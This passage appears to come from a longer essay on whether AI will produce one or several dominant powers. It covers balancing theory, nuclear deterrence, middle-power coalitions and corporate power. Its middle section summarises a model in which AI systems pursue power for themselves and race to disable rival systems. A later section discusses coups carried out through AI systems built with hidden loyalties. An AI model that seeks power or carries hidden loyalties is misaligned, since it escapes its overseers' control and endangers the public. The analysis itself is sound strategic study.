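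This slow spread was partly deliberate. The physics soon became known, but making the material for a bomb takes large, conspicuous factories, and the two superpowers both wanted to stop others from building them. They backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the United States pressed its own allies not to acquire bombs. Francis Gavin argues in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) that the standard theory of nuclear deterrence fails to explain this effort. If nuclear weapons make everyone cautious, the United States should not have worried so much about a few more countries having them.

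Nuclear weapons fit poorly with the view that slow spread divides power, because they spread slowly and the world was bipolar for four decades. They didn't cause that by themselves, since the two superpowers also had by far the strongest armed forces. Nuclear weapons have helped states survive much more than they have made them powerful. Britain and France had them and were still second-rank powers. North Korea has them and is poor and isolated, but nobody invades it.

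### Whether the others combine

Kenneth Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* gives the classic reason to expect that no single power will dominate for long. Even if a very strong state behaves well now, other states can't be sure it will continue to, so they build up their own strength or ally with each other. Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler all provoked such coalitions. Waltz expected the same to happen to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed, and called a world with one great power the least durable arrangement.

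He admitted that the theory can't predict when a balance will return, which makes it hard to refute. He also allowed for exceptions. After the Cold War, European governments preferred American leadership to that of another European country, because a dominant power across an ocean seemed less dangerous than one next door.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that American dominance would be durable and peaceful. He and Stephen Brooks later developed the idea that a big enough lead deters other states from balancing against the leader by making it too expensive. A 2011 special issue of the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* on their book, *World Out of Balance*, describes how little came of attempts to balance against the United States. The European Union, China and others had the combined wealth to match it. Yet opposition to the 2003 invasion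 of Iraq produced no formal agreement between China and Russia, and in Europe it produced only a widely mocked summit of France, Germany and a few others.

Simple arithmetic shows why a coalition can fail well before the leader is stronger than everyone else together. Suppose five followers have three units of strength each:

| Leader's strength | Followers needed to outweigh it | What the leader has to do |
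|---|---|---|
| 10 | Four of the five | Keep two of them out |
| 13 | All five | Keep one of them out |
| 16 | More than there are | Nothing |

The leader goes from about three times as strong as each follower in the first row to about five times as strong in the last. If that happens gradually, the followers have no obvious reason to act in any single year. By the time they agree that they should, the leader may only have to offer one of them a good trade deal to stop them.

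Weaker states can also resist without an arms race. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, found traditional balancing against the United States conspicuously absent and argued that the other major powers had instead used diplomacy and international institutions to restrain it. These methods can make a war more expensive for the leading state, but they don't shrink its advantage.

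China's military build-up since then looks much closer to what Waltz had in mind. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, accept that the United States has become less dominant but still rank it safely first. Their critics answer that an American defence budget approaching a trillion dollars, much of it justified by China, would be hard to explain if there were only one great power. Neither side describes a world of three or more equal powers.

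#### A coalition against an AI leader

In their 2019 exchange, Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagreed about what balancing would look like in AI. Kokotajlo thought a coalition would have to hide its discoveries from the leader, or the leader would have the coalition's research as well as its own. A single company can keep a secret, but in a coalition that spans a large part of the world economy, somebody will leak or sell it. The coalition would therefore need to embargo the leader or put a handful of people in control of all the coalition's research. He expected two or three blocs of almost equal strength rather than many.

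Christiano expected the coalition to look much like the existing world economy, in which companies keep their methods private and sell each other the results. He saw no need for anything more organised.

This answer is good if the leader is a company, which loses income when it refuses to sell, but weaker if the leader is a state that can pay for secrecy out of taxes. In practice, the strongest country has also been the one to organise a coalition. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to second-placed China. Those governments evidently saw more to gain from joining the leader than from balancing against it.

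### A model of attack and defence

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the term "the polarity problem" for the question of whether one or several AI systems will end up in control. In a 2023 draft, they model it as a race between attack and defence. In their model, AI systems pursue power for themselves, and each has a reason to disable the others before they become a threat.

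The leader begins its takeoff first, and the follower begins L months later. Takeoff takes both of them T months. After that, the leader needs A months to prepare and carry out an attack, and the follower needs D months to build a defence that works. The leader can strike at T + A, and the follower is safe from L + T + D onwards. So the leader wins if

A < L + D

T appears on both sides and cancels out, so in this model the length of takeoff makes no difference to whether one or several systems survive. This contradicts the usual argument. The outcome depends on how far apart in time the two systems are and how hard it is to attack compared with defending.

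| Time to attack | Time to defend | Follower's lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 6 months | The leader wins |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | Both survive |
| 12 months | 7 months | 6 months | The leader wins |

Both survive only if an attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through an example like the top row, with a lag of months and attacks that take days, and find at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner. The probabilities behind that figure are illustrative, but the conclusion would hold for almost any numbers of that kind.

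T cancels out only because we assume the follower can't start its defence until its own takeoff is over. That seems wrong for a slow takeoff, in which the follower would have useful AI for years beforehand. If it starts its defence two months early, both survive in the bottom row as well. But the leader could also start its attack early, so a slow takeoff helps the follower only if half-finished AI is better at defending than at attacking.

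In cyberwarfare, whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage may depend on how much effort each side makes. If each finds one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. If both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can fix them first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used this kind of reasoning to argue that more investment can shift the advantage from attack to defence. Better AI could therefore make a follower safer, as long as it gets that AI before somebody attacks.

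#### Why a leader that could win might not attack

The simple model does not fit the American nuclear monopoly well. In 1950 the United States had a large lead in bombs, and the Soviet Union was years away from being able to strike back reliably at American cities. The model implies that the United States should have attacked, but American leaders also had to weigh the risk of failure.

In a second version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the leader attacks only if it expects to gain more than it would by leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, the present situation at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If failure means nuclear retaliation, valued at −1,000, the chance has to be above 96 per cent. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than waiting, any chance of success is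 enough.

More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat them all. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of five rivals, and those chances are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of disabling all five. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages an attack, because an AI system that might be behind has good reason to spend its time on defence. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay expected a similar outcome, in which several AI systems could each dominate at some moment but would not dare to try.

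The rivals could also make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly leave this out, because each side has reason to bluff about its strength and the leader could break its promise later. A reader of their draft suggested that AI systems might be able to make agreements they can't break. Several systems would then act as one, so counting independent powers would no longer be very informative.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

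Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of something that makes a failed attack disastrous. They let a state survive even when it is far behind in everything else. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia considers vital. This protection depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker.

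Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race would not rule the world, even with a very large lead. It could still win wars outside the territory of other nuclear powers. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities to defend it. Similarly, a nuclear power that lost the AI race could defend its own territory but not much beyond it. Several states would then be too dangerous to invade, but perhaps only one could get its way abroad.

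AI could threaten a country's ability to launch a second strike by helping an attacker find hidden weapons, cut leaders off from their forces, or stop the missiles that survive. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think such an attack would probably fail. The attacker would have to find every weapon at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and it couldn't test the attack on the real target beforehand. The defender could respond with decoys and other cheap measures that don't need equally good AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may even help the side that is hiding, by making deception more effective.

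Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large lead could threaten deterrence. He argues that deterrence has lasted because a disarming attack is too expensive, not because it is impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can always add missiles for less than its opponent must spend to stop them. If AI did most of the engineering, by the mid-2030s the leader's military hardware might cost a tenth as much, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The rival could build more missiles, but each would cost more than the leader would spend to counter it.

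The direction of this argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is doubtful. In Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production and parts. Pimpale expects this because much of the price of parts also covers research and testing. Even then, a $10 million interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. His example of a reversed balance assumes interceptors that cost $100,000, which would require a hundredfold fall.

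He also doesn't answer the point about certainty. Cheap equipment lets the leading country try harder, but its president would still have to risk the country's cities on a system that nobody had used before. On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument, at least for large arsenals. The case is less clear for smaller arsenals, because an attacker would have much less to find.

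Speed matters more here than in the attack and defence model. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt. Gradual progress gives a threatened state time to move, hide or add to its weapons, so the multipolar argument is right on this point. The exception is progress that other states cannot see. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors but might miss a large improvement in how well the leader analyses the intelligence it already collects.

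A government that expects to lose its deterrent, even mistakenly, may put its forces on higher alert, let machines decide when to retaliate, or attack the leader's AI projects while it still can. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to turn the threat of such attacks into a form of deterrence, in which each power refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

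### Who would hold power if AI spreads slowly

Among states, the most likely outcome is two leading powers, the United States and China. They have the strongest AI developers, the money to continue development, and nuclear weapons. For a third power to join them, some of the middle powers would probably have to act together, because most of them have neither frontier AI nor nuclear weapons.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a group of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, using around three million advanced chips. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. Without delays, the cost averages $125 billion a year, which is less than half a per cent of the group's combined GDP and about a fifth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

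The money exists, but Leicht still doubts that the project will happen. It would have no obvious customers, and it would depend at first on American chips and coding assistants, which Washington could withhold. Britain, Japan and South Korea might each prefer a separate deal with the United States. Any balancing coalition has this same weakness, because the leader doesn't need to defeat the group if it can make a better offer to a few members.

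His second-best plan is for middle powers to own things that AI makes more valuable, such as ASML's chip-printing machines, South Korean memory chips, and factories that can quickly turn a new design into a product. Owning these would give them bargaining power, though not equality, and would give the United States a reason to build replacements at home.

How much middle powers lose by being a few months behind in AI depends on how quickly the rest of the economy moves. If AI discovers a better material and a factory needs two years to start making it, a country that learns of the discovery three months later loses little. Once design, testing and production speed up, Leicht expects the losses from the same three-month delay to compound. He also expects the delay itself to grow as companies release less of what they have. Slow adoption in the leading country would therefore protect middle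 powers for a while, but slow spread of the best models would leave them more exposed.

#### Companies

A few companies might hold more power than most states. During Kokotajlo's exchange with Christiano, another participant imagined an economy in which the leading AI companies' revenue grows fiftyfold while a typical company's only doubles. One board member could then have more influence over the future than any company director has today. Middle powers already have reason to treat these companies almost like governments. Leicht advises them to sign agreements with AI developers instead of with Washington, because the developers would then lobby to preserve them.

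Governments can usually bring a company under control, but it may take a long time. Parliament put the East India Company under a supervisory board in 1784, nearly twenty years after the Company began taxing Bengal, and took over its territory only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. An AI company has no army and keeps its data centres on land that a government controls, so it should be easier to restrain. However, officials have to know what the company has, which is hard to find out if it uses its best models only for its own research. After a few years of fast progress, the government might also depend on the company's systems to do its own work.

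#### A faction inside a state

If the government does take control, it matters who within the government holds it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this question. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did those jobs would remove this check if they obeyed one person. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into systems that the state later buys, or use capabilities that nobody else in the country has.

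The danger of a small group taking over a country is greatest when few people have access to the best AI systems, so slow spread makes it worse. Such a takeover could happen without changing the number of great powers. Two rival states can deter each other while a group inside one of them seizes power, because nuclear weapons and foreign alliances don't protect a country against its own leaders.

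Giving parliament, the courts and the armed forces access to equally capable systems would make a coup harder, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak the technology or have it stolen. A government worried about foreign rivals will want to keep its best AI within a small circle. This incentive grows stronger the more evenly matched those rivals are.
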